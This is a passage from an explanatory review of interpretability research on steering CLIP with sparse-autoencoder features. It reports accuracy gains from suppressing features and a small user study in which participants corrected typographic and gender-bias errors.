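Their attempts to remove misleading associations had smaller effects. When CLIP classified celebrities as male or female, suppressing features for blond hair raised accuracy for the worst-classified group from 77.8% to 81.1%. All the published accuracies for this group are multiples of 1/180, so the gain is probably six more photographs classified correctly. For birds on an unusual background, accuracy rose from 22.4% to 24.6%. Suppressing the model's original neurons in the same way helped even less.

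In *From Attribution to Action*, Labarta, Dreyer and colleagues (2026) studied how people use steering tools. Eight machine-learning researchers and engineers, seven of whom had never steered a network, tried to correct CLIP's errors in interviews of about 40 minutes. In one task, text written over a picture misled CLIP, and in the other, CLIP assigned women to lower-status professions than men. The tool listed SAE features by their estimated contribution to the prediction and showed example images for each. Participants could multiply a feature's activation by any factor from 0 to 2, which keeps it fairly close to normal values.

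All eight participants corrected the errors in both tasks, after an average of 2.1 attempts in the first and 1.5 in the second. Seven did so mainly by suppressing features. One participant suppressed text features and then strengthened banana features, which lowered the probability of "zebra" from 72% to 11% and raised that of "banana" to 80%. Another corrected the text error in four attempts without recognising what was wrong. The researchers point out that the errors were easy to see, so the perfect success rate is weak evidence of how people would do on harder problems. Participants may have favoured suppression because the tool listed the features behind the wrong answer first.

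Only one participant understood that the control multiplied the activation. Several thought it changed the network's weights, which would have altered the model's behaviour on every image. Each correction actually applied to a single image, and the study did not measure how the same change would affect other images. Three participants worried that changing one feature might disturb other features, and three said that correcting one prediction does not show that the change will generalise. One proposed that the tool display a global score, so users could see whether a local correction was worth its effects elsewhere.
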